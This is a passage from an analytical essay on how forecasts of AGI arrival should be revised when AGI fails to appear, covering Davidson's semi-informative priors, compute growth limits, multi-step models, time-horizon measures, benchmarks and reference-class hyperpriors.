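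According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of publicly known size is xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Davidson's conservative assumptions imply 6.5×10^26 FLOP in 2036, so the field went through nearly all the trials they spread over sixteen years in about five. His aggressive assumptions imply 6.5×10^29 FLOP in 2036, but training runs would reach that size around 2030 if they grew fivefold a year from Grok 4.

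None of these extra trials has produced AGI by his definition. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Publications* listed a test of six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The step from GPT-3 to Grok 4 adds about 750 failed trials to the earlier 4,090. They lower the estimated chance per trial by only 7%, from 1/10,400 to 1/11,200, because the compute rule had given AGI a 7% chance of arriving during them. Having fewer trials left matters more. Davidson's aggressive case allowed for about 1,470 trials between 2020 and 2036, and half of them have already failed. If compute stopped growing at the level he assumed for 2036, the remaining chance of AGI would be about 6%, compared with 13% when he wrote. If compute grows past that level, the chance is higher, so a forecaster now needs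 to estimate how long the growth will last.

### If there is an upper limit on the compute required

Under Davidson's rules, failures to build AGI always lower the estimated chance of success per trial, but they raise it in a model that limits the compute AGI needs to a fixed range.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that training AGI will take between 10^24 and 10^34 FLOP, and gives each of the ten tenfold steps in that range a 10% chance of containing the requirement (a log-uniform distribution). If a run of 5×10^26 FLOP doesn't produce AGI, it rules out the first 2.7 steps, and the remaining 7.3 share all the probability. The next tenfold increase then has a 1/7.3 chance of success, or about 14%. Failure raises the chance for the next step, as it did for the next drawer in the letter puzzle. Under Davidson's compute rule, the failures from GPT-3 to Grok 4 instead lower the chance for the next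 tenfold increase from 2.2% to 2.0%.

The increase to 14% depends on the range having an end. If the forecaster had put the upper limit at 10^44, the chance per tenfold increase would have risen only from 5% to 5.8%. She has never observed the end of the range, so if compute passed 10^33 without AGI, she would do better to question her limit than to feel certain that the next tenfold increase would produce it.

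The best-known forecast of this kind is *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute AGI might need by comparing it with biological processes, then projected when the largest training run would reach that amount. Davidson uses two such comparisons. A brain performing 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in thirty years. Cotra estimates that the nervous systems of all animals performed about 10^41 over evolution. Cotra weighted several such figures, and Sarma and colleagues report that her median date for AGI was around 2050.

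Recent training runs offer a rough test of some of these comparisons. Training Grok 4 used about 500 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing. Anyone who thought 10^24 FLOP was sufficient must either abandon that view or conclude that today's algorithms are much less efficient than the brain. Davidson was more cautious and gave AGI an even chance of having arrived by that level of compute, which is still consistent with its not having arrived.

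Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by roughly 30% a year, but later data put the improvement at 200% a year, which means it tripled annually. John Crox had already put such data from Epoch into Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's and allowed for AI speeding up its own development. The new data moved the model's median date from 2043 to 2030. Sarma and colleagues' figure of 2030 for updated compute models comes from the same analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

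Non-arrival alone would have moved that model's median slightly later, but the new growth figures moved it thirteen years earlier. In a compute model, an error about how fast the inputs grow can easily outweigh the update from non-arrival.

The reassessment also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, who criticised the model for using single values where it should have used distributions. This may be why the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected instead that social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input to keep it respectable. The author replied that she had used the only suitable study, which left her little room to adjust anything. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra later shortened her timelines, she gave about five reasons, none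 of which was simply faster algorithmic progress.

Davidson took his exchange rate between research and compute from that same ImageNet study of algorithms. If efficiency had tripled in each of the seven years, one doubling of research would have been worth about eleven doublings of compute. With a rate of ten, Davidson's figures for 2036 fall from 7% and 13% to 4.4% and 8.1%. The correction that brings Cotra's date closer therefore makes AGI by 2036 look less likely under Davidson's compute rule, because each compute trial is worth less if algorithms contribute more to progress.

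### Whether the yearly chance peaks this decade

If compute drives progress and its rapid growth can't last, the yearly chance of AGI should peak while that growth continues and then fall. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AGI will either arrive within a fairly short window, such as this decade, or its yearly probability will drop significantly, according to a summary of his 2025 essay in Web Directions' *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. In the Limitless interview *Dwarkesh Patel*, he argued that training compute cannot grow fourfold a year beyond 2028, or 2030 at most, because the field will reach the limits of available power, advanced chip factories and the share of GDP it can afford. He still gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040, according to Limitless.

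80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, says 2028 to 2032 could be a decisive period for AI. AI has grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses, but by 2032 there may be little left to take, and the next model might cost $1 trillion or more to train. Benjamin Todd, the organisation's co-founder, has made a similar case. Both expect progress to slow rather than stop if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

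Ryan Greenblatt also expects compute growth to slow around 2029, but the yearly chance in his forecast peaks later, if it peaks at all. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he gave a 15% chance that AI could fully automate AI research, a narrower milestone than AGI, by the start of 2029 and a 45% chance by the start of 2033. These numbers imply a yearly chance of about 5% up to 2029 and 10% over the next four years. A forecaster can therefore expect compute growth to slow and still give the early 2030s a higher yearly chance than the late 2020s, because the remaining work may be nearly finished by then.

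The best evidence for a slowdown is that frontier labs can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share will reach about 80% within five years, and after that their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

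A second limit, on the length of training runs, may come sooner. Epoch AI found that longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

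Spending has not slowed yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast said in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, against costs of $10–15 million, so profits could pay for more training. This makes a sudden collapse in funding less likely, but it doesn't remove the limits on power and chip production.

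The size of the drop also depends on how much growth slows. The table shows the yearly chance under two models, both starting from a failure at 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly growth in the largest training run | Trials a year | Davidson's compute rule | Range of 10^24 to 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold, the trend since 2020 | 162 | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| 2.5-fold, the recent growth in new AI chip capacity | 92 | 0.8% | 5.5% |
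| 49%, from better chips with constant spending | 40 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 18 | 0.16% | 1.1% |

The ninefold drop happens only if spending levels off and chips also improve more slowly. If the largest companies only slowed to the growth rate of new chip capacity, the yearly chance would fall by less than half.

Better algorithms could make the yearly chance fall even less. If they keep tripling the value of each unit of compute every year, a slowdown in compute growth from fivefold to 20% a year cuts the growth of effective compute from fifteenfold to 3.6-fold, and the yearly chance in the range model falls by only about half. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes this into account and concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.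 It assumes that AI will not improve its own software fast enough to make up for scarce compute, but that possibility is the main reason to doubt that progress must slow when compute growth does.

Toby Ord argues that some recent gains were one-offs. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models came from letting them think for longer, and the world doesn't have enough chips to repeat that increase. Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed, may use compute only a millionth as efficiently as earlier training did. Epoch replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, and the evidence for the one-millionth figure is thin and comes from older models. 80,000 Hours adds that when returns from scaling one thing diminished, companies repeatedly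 found something else to scale. Measuring only the compute used in the largest training run would miss some of these changes.

### If 2030 passes without AGI

The range model roughly illustrates what non-arrival would mean on Patel's view. Suppose the largest run stands at 5×10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 (probably an underestimate), grows fivefold a year through 2030 and then grows by 20% a year. The forecaster gives AGI a 38% chance of arriving in those first four years. If it doesn't arrive, her estimate of the yearly chance falls from 13% in 2030 to 1.8% in 2031, and her median date moves from 2041, as estimated at the start of 2027, to 2059. If the largest run instead grew by 49% a year after 2030, the median would move from 2035 to 2044.

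Her estimated chance that AGI would arrive during the next tenfold increase in compute would have risen from 14% to 22%, but that increase would now take almost thirteen years at 20% annual growth, up from seventeen months. Her yearly chance would therefore have fallen even though she had not learned that AGI was harder to reach than she had thought. She had expected the slowdown, so her 2027 forecast already included most of that fall.

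A less confident forecaster might give a 20% chance in 2027 that no amount of compute would be enough to reach AGI with current methods. Four more years without AGI would raise that chance to 29%. This is a modest change, though the delay would probably feel like a great disappointment.

Non-arrival could also cause the slowdown. Davidson thought a $100 billion training run plausible only if earlier spending had produced promising results, and Epoch makes continued growth conditional on AI transforming the economy. If investors lose patience, the failures reduce both the number of future trials and the estimated chance that each will succeed. Astral Codex Ten guesses that a collapse in investment would delay progress by only a year or two, since Google or another rich company could buy the data centres cheaply and carry on. A commenter replied that nobody would then build new chip factories,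 so the amount of compute added each year would stop growing. If so, the range model implies a much longer delay, because with a constant yearly addition, each tenfold increase in total compute takes ten times as long as the one before.

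## Models with several steps, and evidence of partial progress

In all the rules so far, a single successful trial produces AGI. Davidson's calendar-year rule therefore gives the highest yearly chance to 1957, the first year of research, and a lower chance to every later year. But AGI seems more likely to have arrived in 1970 than in 1957, because researchers had to solve several problems first.

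Davidson models AGI as several parts, all of which researchers must achieve. The parts might be abilities such as vision, language and planning, or separate breakthroughs. A single-part model is accurate only if the parts are highly correlated. He argues that a model with several parts is better if even two of them are independent.

### Parts that can come in any order

In Davidson's conjunctive model, each part has its own unknown yearly chance, which the forecaster estimates with the same formula as before. Because the parts are independent, the chance that all k of them are finished within t years is the chance for one part raised to the power k. With one virtual success, this is

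P(AGI within t years) = [t / (N − 1 + t)]^k

where 1/N is now the first-trial probability for each part.

If AGI required two parts, each with the first-trial probability of 1/300 previously assigned to AGI as a whole, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 1.4%. Davidson doesn't lower his estimate this way, because he thinks 1/300 already allows for AGI needing several achievements. The past projects he compared AI with probably needed several too, and he chose a low figure partly because AGI seems to need especially many. He therefore keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25% and raises the first-trial probability of each part as the number of parts grows, to 1/100 with two parts, 1/30 with five and 1/17 with ten.

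The table gives the yearly chance of AGI that follows from these assumptions.

| Years without AGI so far | One part | Two parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 20 | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.04% |
| 70 | 0.27% | 0.34% | 0.45% |
| 200 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.34% |

With two parts, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero because researchers would have to finish both in the first year. The chance rises as they become more likely to have finished one already. But each year without AGI is also evidence that whatever is missing is hard, and this eventually outweighs the expected progress. With two parts, the yearly chance peaks after about 70 years, which is roughly now, and with 100 parts it peaks in the 2040s. A forecaster who had used the two-part model since 1956 would have raised her estimate of the yearly chance every year, even though she learned only that AGI had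 not arrived.

Her forecast for 2036 would still have been close to the forecast with one part. Starting from 1/300, Davidson gets 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. Starting from 1/50, he gets 12%, 14% and 15%. The figures rise because he keeps the total probability for the first century fixed, so the probability that extra parts remove from the early decades moves to later ones.

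The differences are small because Davidson assumes only that at least one part was missing in 2020. In the two-part model, there is a 56% chance that exactly one was missing, which gives AGI an 8.9% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 44% chance that both were missing, which gives it a 0.8% chance. The weighted average is 5.4%. In the 100-part model, AGI can have a 25% chance of arriving in the first century only if each part is very easy, so the forecaster should expect that researchers had finished about 98 of them by 2020.

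The results also depend on Davidson's choice to fix the total chance over the first 100 years. If he fixed it over the first 500 years instead, the yearly chance would stay low for longer. A forecaster who starts from 1/1,000, assumes 100 parts and fixes the 500-year total gives AGI about a 0.1% chance by 2036, compared with 1.5% in the single-part model. Davidson thinks it reasonable to give this view some weight but not to be confident in it.

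### Steps that must come in order

Some achievements depend on earlier ones. In Davidson's sequential model, researchers can start a step only after finishing the previous one, and can finish at most one step per trial. He had to simulate this model because it has no simple formula.

The yearly chance again starts near zero, rises and then slowly declines, but it stays low for longer and rises more later. With ten steps, it overtakes the yearly chance in the single-part model after about 50 years of effort, and from then on the two are within a factor of roughly two of each other. They stay this close because, as before, the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, and there may be only one.

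In Davidson's model, the yearly chance of finishing the whole sequence eventually falls because a long wait is evidence that the remaining steps are hard. If each step had a known, constant yearly chance of being completed, the yearly chance of finishing the sequence would rise and then level off.

### An unknown number of breakthroughs

Davidson suggests that future work could treat the number of parts as uncertain. Maresca (2025) does something similar in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* to study how households would save if they expected transformative AI. He uses the term for AI that greatly speeds up economic growth and replaces human labour, an economic milestone that is not quite the same as AGI.

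In his model, transformative AI arrives after n breakthroughs, and each month is a trial that may produce one. The monthly chance of a breakthrough is uncertain and follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b. For a given n, the probability that the last breakthrough comes in month T is

C(T − 1, n − 1) × B(a + n, b + T − n) / B(a, b)

Here C is the number of ways to place the first n − 1 breakthroughs in the earlier months, and B is the beta function. This is a negative beta-binomial distribution, which reduces to Laplace's rule with monthly trials when n, a and b are all 1. Maresca then averages over a limited range of values for n, adds up the monthly probabilities to get yearly ones, and moves any probability beyond 60 years to "never".

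He uses the beta distribution because some breakthroughs may be harder than others. But the standard form of the formula applies a single monthly chance to all of them, so slow progress on one breakthrough is evidence that the rest will be slow too. Davidson's model doesn't allow that inference because it treats the parts as independent.

Maresca fits the distribution to published forecasts from Cotra and Metaculus. He plots the fitted curves but does not state the range of n or the values of a and b, so the example here uses invented numbers. A forecaster knows that the monthly chance of a breakthrough is 1%, and thinks transformative AI is equally likely to need one, two or three breakthroughs. After twenty years without transformative AI, her probability that it needs three has risen from 33% to 59%, and her probability that it needs only one has fallen to 9%. Yet she now gives transformative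 AI a 0.59% chance of arriving next month, up from 0.33% at the start, because although she expects it to need more breakthroughs than she first thought, she also thinks much of the work is probably done. If the monthly chance were uncertain too, the long wait would lower her estimate of it, and at some point her forecast for the next month would start to fall.

Maresca's households revise their forecasts once a year by Bayesian filtering. The calculation here is the same as for a fixed forecast, except that the shape of the curve comes from a model of breakthroughs. The households don't observe the breakthroughs. Maresca calls this passive learning and leaves for future work a version in which households count breakthroughs.

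These revisions affect interest rates because Maresca assumes that richer households will control more of the AI labour. In his main case, a household that is 10% richer when transformative AI arrives gets 10% more AI labour, and productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year. Households compete to save, and the one-year interest rate starts at 9.9% with Cotra's forecast and 16.3% with the Metaculus one. The rate would be about 3% if wealth made no difference to who controlled the AI.

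The extra interest grows with the chance that transformative AI will arrive in the coming year. If it does not arrive, the rate under the Metaculus forecast spikes within the first five years and then declines. Under Cotra's forecast, the rate rises gradually and then declines modestly. The figures are not realistic, since they depend on households saving about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme.

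### When measured capability makes non-arrival redundant

A forecaster who knows how many parts are unfinished can reach very different conclusions from the isolated observer, who does not learn which parts are finished. Davidson illustrates this by giving each part a first-trial probability of 1/2 in 1956 and supposing that certain parts are known to be unfinished in 2020.

| Parts known to be missing in 2020 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
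|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

These figures would be the same if AGI had originally needed 1,000 parts and researchers had already finished 997 of them. Because the parts are assumed to be independent, 997 successes are no evidence that the last three will be easy. Davidson points out that this is a strong assumption. If the same thing, such as more compute, had helped with most of the finished parts, we could reasonably expect it to help with the rest.

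He also offers a simpler way to use knowledge of the present. If today's systems are limited enough to rule out AGI within five years, the forecaster can treat those years as if they had already passed without it. When he did this in 2021 for the years up to 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. This is consistent with the earlier point that a forecaster shouldn't lower her estimate just because she expects to lower it later, since here she has evidence about those years.

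With a good enough measure of progress, non-arrival adds nothing at all. Suppose AGI arrives when some measure of capability reaches a known level. Call today's reading c, let N stand for non-arrival so far, and let D be any claim about the future arrival date. By Bayes' rule,

P(D | c, N) = P(N | c, D) × P(D | c) / P(N | c)

If c is below the required level and capability has never been higher, AGI cannot have arrived. P(N | c) and P(N | c, D) are then both 1, which leaves

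P(D | c, N) = P(D | c)

Anyone who fits a model to today's capability and then lowers the resulting probability because seventy years have passed without AGI counts the same evidence twice. A driver who has just passed the 60-kilometre marker on a 100-kilometre road likewise learns nothing more from being told that she hasn't arrived. Davidson accepts that his framework is less useful when people can measure what fraction of the work is done, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip.

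AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one such forecast. It gives dates for milestones including superintelligence and an "automated coder", meaning the full automation of coding. Its date for the automated coder relies heavily on time horizons, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system is predicted to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

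In such a model, another year without an automated coder matters much less than how much the horizon grew during that year. A forecaster who expects the horizon to double every seven months expects it to grow about 3.3-fold in a year. If it only doubles in that year, she has reason to expect a later date for the automated coder, even though she never thought it would arrive that year.

Even accurate measurements of current AI progress leave forecasts very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, is extremely sensitive to how time horizons will grow. A single parameter, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Non-arrival would help little in choosing between those dates, because time-horizon measurements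 should show, well before the end of 2028, whether growth is speeding up.

Non-arrival does add information beyond the horizon reading if the required level is unknown, as it did for the forecaster who was unsure how much compute AGI needs. If she thinks the horizon required for an automated coder is equally likely to fall in each of the ten doublings between 4 hours and 4,096 hours, reaching 16 hours without an automated coder raises the chance for the next doubling from 10% to 12.5%.

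Time-horizon measurements have become less certain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon also depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that it is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be only about four times longer. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or two and a half years of progress at one doubling every seven months. A forecaster who uses the wrong set of tasks could therefore misjudge current progress by much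 more than she would change her forecast after another year of non-arrival.

As long as AI systems fail many software tasks that experts can complete, forecasters can tell from the horizon alone that AGI has not arrived. If systems come to complete nearly all of these tasks, the horizon will no longer be enough, because a system could write any program and still be unable to run a company or negotiate. The fact that AGI has not arrived would then be informative again, as evidence that AGI requires something the software tasks don't measure.

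### When a benchmark is solved and AGI does not follow

AI systems have already solved many tests that once looked hard. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of the benchmark's release. This could mean either that fewer steps remain before AGI or that AGI requires more steps than people supposed.

Davidson's figures for missing parts show how the same result can rightly make one forecaster more pessimistic about AGI and another more optimistic. Suppose that in 2020 Amy thinks a certain benchmark is equally likely to measure the only missing part of AGI or one of four missing parts. Her chance of AGI by 2036 is the average of 20% and 0.2%, or about 10%. Ben is sure that four parts are missing, so his chance is 0.2%. Soon afterwards a system solves the benchmark, and AGI does not follow. Both now believe that three parts are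 missing, so Amy lowers her chance to 0.8% and Ben raises his to the same figure.

A forecaster's reaction should therefore depend on what she thought the benchmark measured before anyone solved it. If she had expected a system that passed the benchmark to be AGI, or close to it, she has to admit that her list of steps was too short and can't treat the result purely as progress.

But a longer list of steps need not mean a later date. Someone who had expected two more steps of ten years each, and now expects six of two years each, should move her date from twenty years away to twelve. How quickly systems solve new benchmarks is evidence about how long each step takes, if the benchmarks measure real steps. Sarma and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. Test questions leak into training data, and developers optimise their systems for well-known tests, so a system may score highly without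 having gained the ability being tested.

Success on unfamiliar work would be better evidence that few steps remain. Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. There would also be more reason to think few steps remain if systems that passed a benchmark then did well on private tests of the same ability and in jobs that depend on it.

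The case for a longer list would be stronger if systems kept passing tests without becoming much more useful in the jobs those tests were meant to represent, or if each new test exposed a weakness that nobody had mentioned before. GPT-6 Astra's results partly fit this pattern, since it solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 in its best setup but did much worse on office workflows. But office work was already a known requirement, so this result is mainly evidence against the view that learning unfamiliar games was the last major obstacle.

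The gap Redwood Research found between easily checked and hard-to-check tasks is harder to interpret. The author took the long horizons on easily checked tasks as a sign that AI was further along than he had thought, and expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. That seems reasonable for software and AI research. But if the gap keeps widening, hard-to-check work may turn out to be a separate part of AGI, and success on other tasks would then be weak evidence of progress on it.

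Forecasters could test these interpretations by writing down what they think AI still lacks before the next systems appear. The ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage chose for their bet are a rough example. If later systems fail only at listed tasks, and at fewer of them each year, the list was probably about right and fewer steps remain. If a system can do all ten and still falls short of AGI, the list was incomplete, and forecasters who relied on it should add steps to their models as well as remove completed ones.

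## Revising the reference classes as well as the estimate

A forecaster who finds that her list of steps was incomplete has to change her model. She can prepare for some of these changes by starting with a hyperprior, a weighted set of update rules, instead of a single rule. Davidson recommends this because nobody can be sure of the right first-trial probability, start date or definition of a trial.

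When years pass without AGI, she revises the weights in three steps:

1. She takes the weight that each rule deserved before any failures.
2. She multiplies it by the probability that the rule gave to the failures she has now seen.
3. She divides each result by the total, so that the weights again add up to one.

In one of Davidson's examples, three rules start with equal weight. All three count calendar years from 1956 and use one virtual success, but their first-trial probabilities are 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Under a rule with first-trial probability 1/N, the probability of n straight failures is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). For the 64 failures through 2020, the three rules give probabilities of 9/73, 99/163 and 999/1,063, respectively.

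| First-trial probability | Initial weight | Chance it gave to 64 failures | Weight × chance | Weight after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33.3% | 12.3% | 4.1% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33.3% | 60.7% | 20.2% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 33.3% | 94.0% | 31.3% | 56% | 1.5% |

With the new weights, the chance of AGI by 2036 averages 5.4%. If she had left the weights equal, it would have been 9.5%.

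Most of the difference comes from the rule that starts at 1/10. Without it, equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1,000 become 39% and 61%, and updating the weights lowers the chance by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. The failures were only about one and a half times as likely under 1/1,000 as under 1/100, so they shift little weight. Between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 they shift almost none, and the chance falls only from 0.82% to 0.80%.

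The failures lower her estimate in two ways. In 1956 the average yearly chance under the three rules was 3.7%. Learning within each rule lowers this to 0.69% by 2021, and moving weight towards the more pessimistic rules lowers it further, to 0.37%.

This creates a small risk of counting the same uncertainty twice, since the number of virtual successes already reflects how unsure she is about the difficulty of AGI. Davidson checks this with a rule that starts with a 1/300 yearly chance of AGI and has 0.5 virtual successes. After a hundred failures, the chance is 1/500. If he replaces the rule with an equal mixture of rules starting at 1/200 and 1/600, the chance after the same failures is 1/550. Raising the virtual successes from 0.5 to 0.65 restores the original figure, so the correction is minor.

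### Why the weights cannot stay fixed

Davidson at first thought revising the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through an example about a button that might make a sound.

Alex gives 50% to the theory that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and 50% to the theory that the button never makes one. He never changes these weights, so before each press he gives a sound a 25% chance. Multiplying across three presses, he gives three silent ones a chance of 0.75³, or 42%. But he also gives the button a 50% chance of never making a sound, and three silent presses can't be less likely than that.

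If Alex instead calculates the chance of three silent presses under each theory and averages the two, he gets (12.5% + 100%)/2, or 56%. Someone could exploit the difference. Alex would accept 42p for a ticket that pays £1 after three silent presses if he priced it press by press, and he would buy the same ticket for 56p if he priced it theory by theory. He loses 14p whether or not the button makes a sound.

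A forecaster who always gave each of the three AGI rules a third of the weight would have nearly the same problem. Averaging the rules' figures for the whole period gives a 56% probability of 64 years without AGI. Averaging afresh each year with fixed weights gives 42%. If she revises the weights every year, both methods give 56%.

### A hyperprior is one larger forecast

Changing the weights may look like changing one's mind about the method, but it is ordinary conditioning. If the rules have survival functions S₁, S₂ and S₃ and initial weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the whole mixture has the survival function

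S(n) = w₁S₁(n) + w₂S₂(n) + w₃S₃(n)

For the three rules in the example, S(64) is 55.7% and S(80) is 52.7%. The chance of AGI in the sixteen years after 2020 is therefore 1 − 52.7/55.7, or 5.4%, the same answer as before. The forecaster can treat the mixture as a single fixed forecast and remove the years that have passed, without calculating the revised weights.

Someone in 1956 could have calculated that 5.4% in advance, as the probability she would assign if AGI had not arrived by 2021. The hyperprior lets her learn which rule fits the record better, but only in ways her initial list and weights already implied.

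For this to work, the initial weights must not reflect the failure to develop AGI so far. Davidson warns against giving a rule a low initial weight because it implied that AGI would probably arrive early. The multiplication in the second step already lowers the rule's weight for that reason, so a low initial weight would penalise it twice.

### "AGI is impossible" as one of the rules

The list can also include the claim that nobody can ever build AGI. If that claim is true, every attempt is certain to fail, so its weight never falls while AGI fails to arrive. How fast its weight rises depends on the alternative. Davidson initially assigns 20% to impossibility and the other 80% to a rule based on calendar years.

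| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 | The same chance with no weight on "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

The third column rises and then falls. Someone who started at 1/10 in 1956 now gives AGI by 2036 a lower chance than someone who started at 1/100. She expected AGI to come quickly if it was possible at all, so she takes its absence as a sign that it is impossible.

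Swings this large are one of Davidson's reasons for avoiding high first-trial probabilities, especially those above 1/20. He can defend this as consistent with his rule against using the failures to choose the starting weights, because a forecaster in 1956 could have made the same judgement without knowing that the failures would happen. She could have asked herself whether 64 years without success would convince her that AGI was impossible. If her answer was no, she didn't really believe in a first-trial probability of 1/10.

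Davidson also raises the weight on impossibility slightly to cover the view that AGI has so many independent parts that researchers had almost no chance of finishing them within a century. That view implies nearly the same probability of AGI by 2036 as impossibility does, but a very different one by 2500.

### How Davidson reaches 8%

Davidson's overall estimate combines rules that count calendar years, research effort and compute, and gives some weight to human-level machine intelligence being impossible. He makes three versions of the calculation.

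| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on the calendar-year rule | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on the researcher-year rule | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute rules | 0 | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on "AGI is impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on late start dates | 0 | 15% | 80% |
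| Yearly growth in research effort | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

He rounds these to 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The low version also uses 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1. In the central version, half of the 30% weight on compute goes to a rule based on the computation that evolution used. That rule applies only once training runs pass 10²¹ FLOP, and it accounts for all of the 15% weight on late start dates.

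Davidson set the weights by intuition, and he calls both ends of the range quite extreme because each combines several pessimistic or several optimistic choices. The range is therefore not a confidence interval. The absence of AGI so far explains little of the low figure, because 64 years without AGI already had probabilities of 94% and 90% under its calendar-year and researcher-year rules, so the weights hardly changed.

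*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* reports a combined forecast with a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median after 2100. It adds that reweighting the rules and allowing for impossibility don't change the final numbers very much. That is true for the inputs Davidson prefers, but with a first-trial probability of 1/10, allowing for impossibility cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to a third.

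### Which reference classes belong on the list

Everything so far assumes that the right rules were on the original list. Davidson's reviewers proposed several reference classes that he did not use. One was the automation of work, with AGI defined as machines doing 90% of today's jobs. Another was the growth of the world economy, with AGI defined as output passing some milestone. Each would give AGI a different starting chance.

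Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and success rates differ between them. AGI is an ambitious technology, a piece of software, a goal that researchers have announced too early several times, and a project with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. The standard advice, from Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The narrowest class for AGI is attempts to build it, which has no completed cases. Every broader class leaves out something that might matter.

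Alan Hájek, one of Davidson's reviewers, argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the reference class problem. An account of probability can escape the problem by putting almost no limits on belief, but then it gives no guidance about what to believe. Giving guidance requires specifying which features of the case matter, which raises the same problem.

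Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. AGI's chance given that it is an ambitious technology and its chance given that it resembles a mathematical conjecture are then separate facts that don't contradict each other, so there is no puzzle about which is the true one. But the forecaster still has to decide which figure to use, because she has to act on one.

A forecaster can use a hyperprior to spread her belief over several reference classes, but she still has to choose which classes to include. The record of failures also does little to distinguish between the sensible ones. Suppose two classes suggest first-trial probabilities of 1/170 and 1/300. The probability of seventy years without AGI is 71% under the first and 81% under the second, so the record favours 1/300 by only 1.15 to 1. Her arguments about what AI resembles will matter far more than the record.

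### Adding a class that nobody had considered

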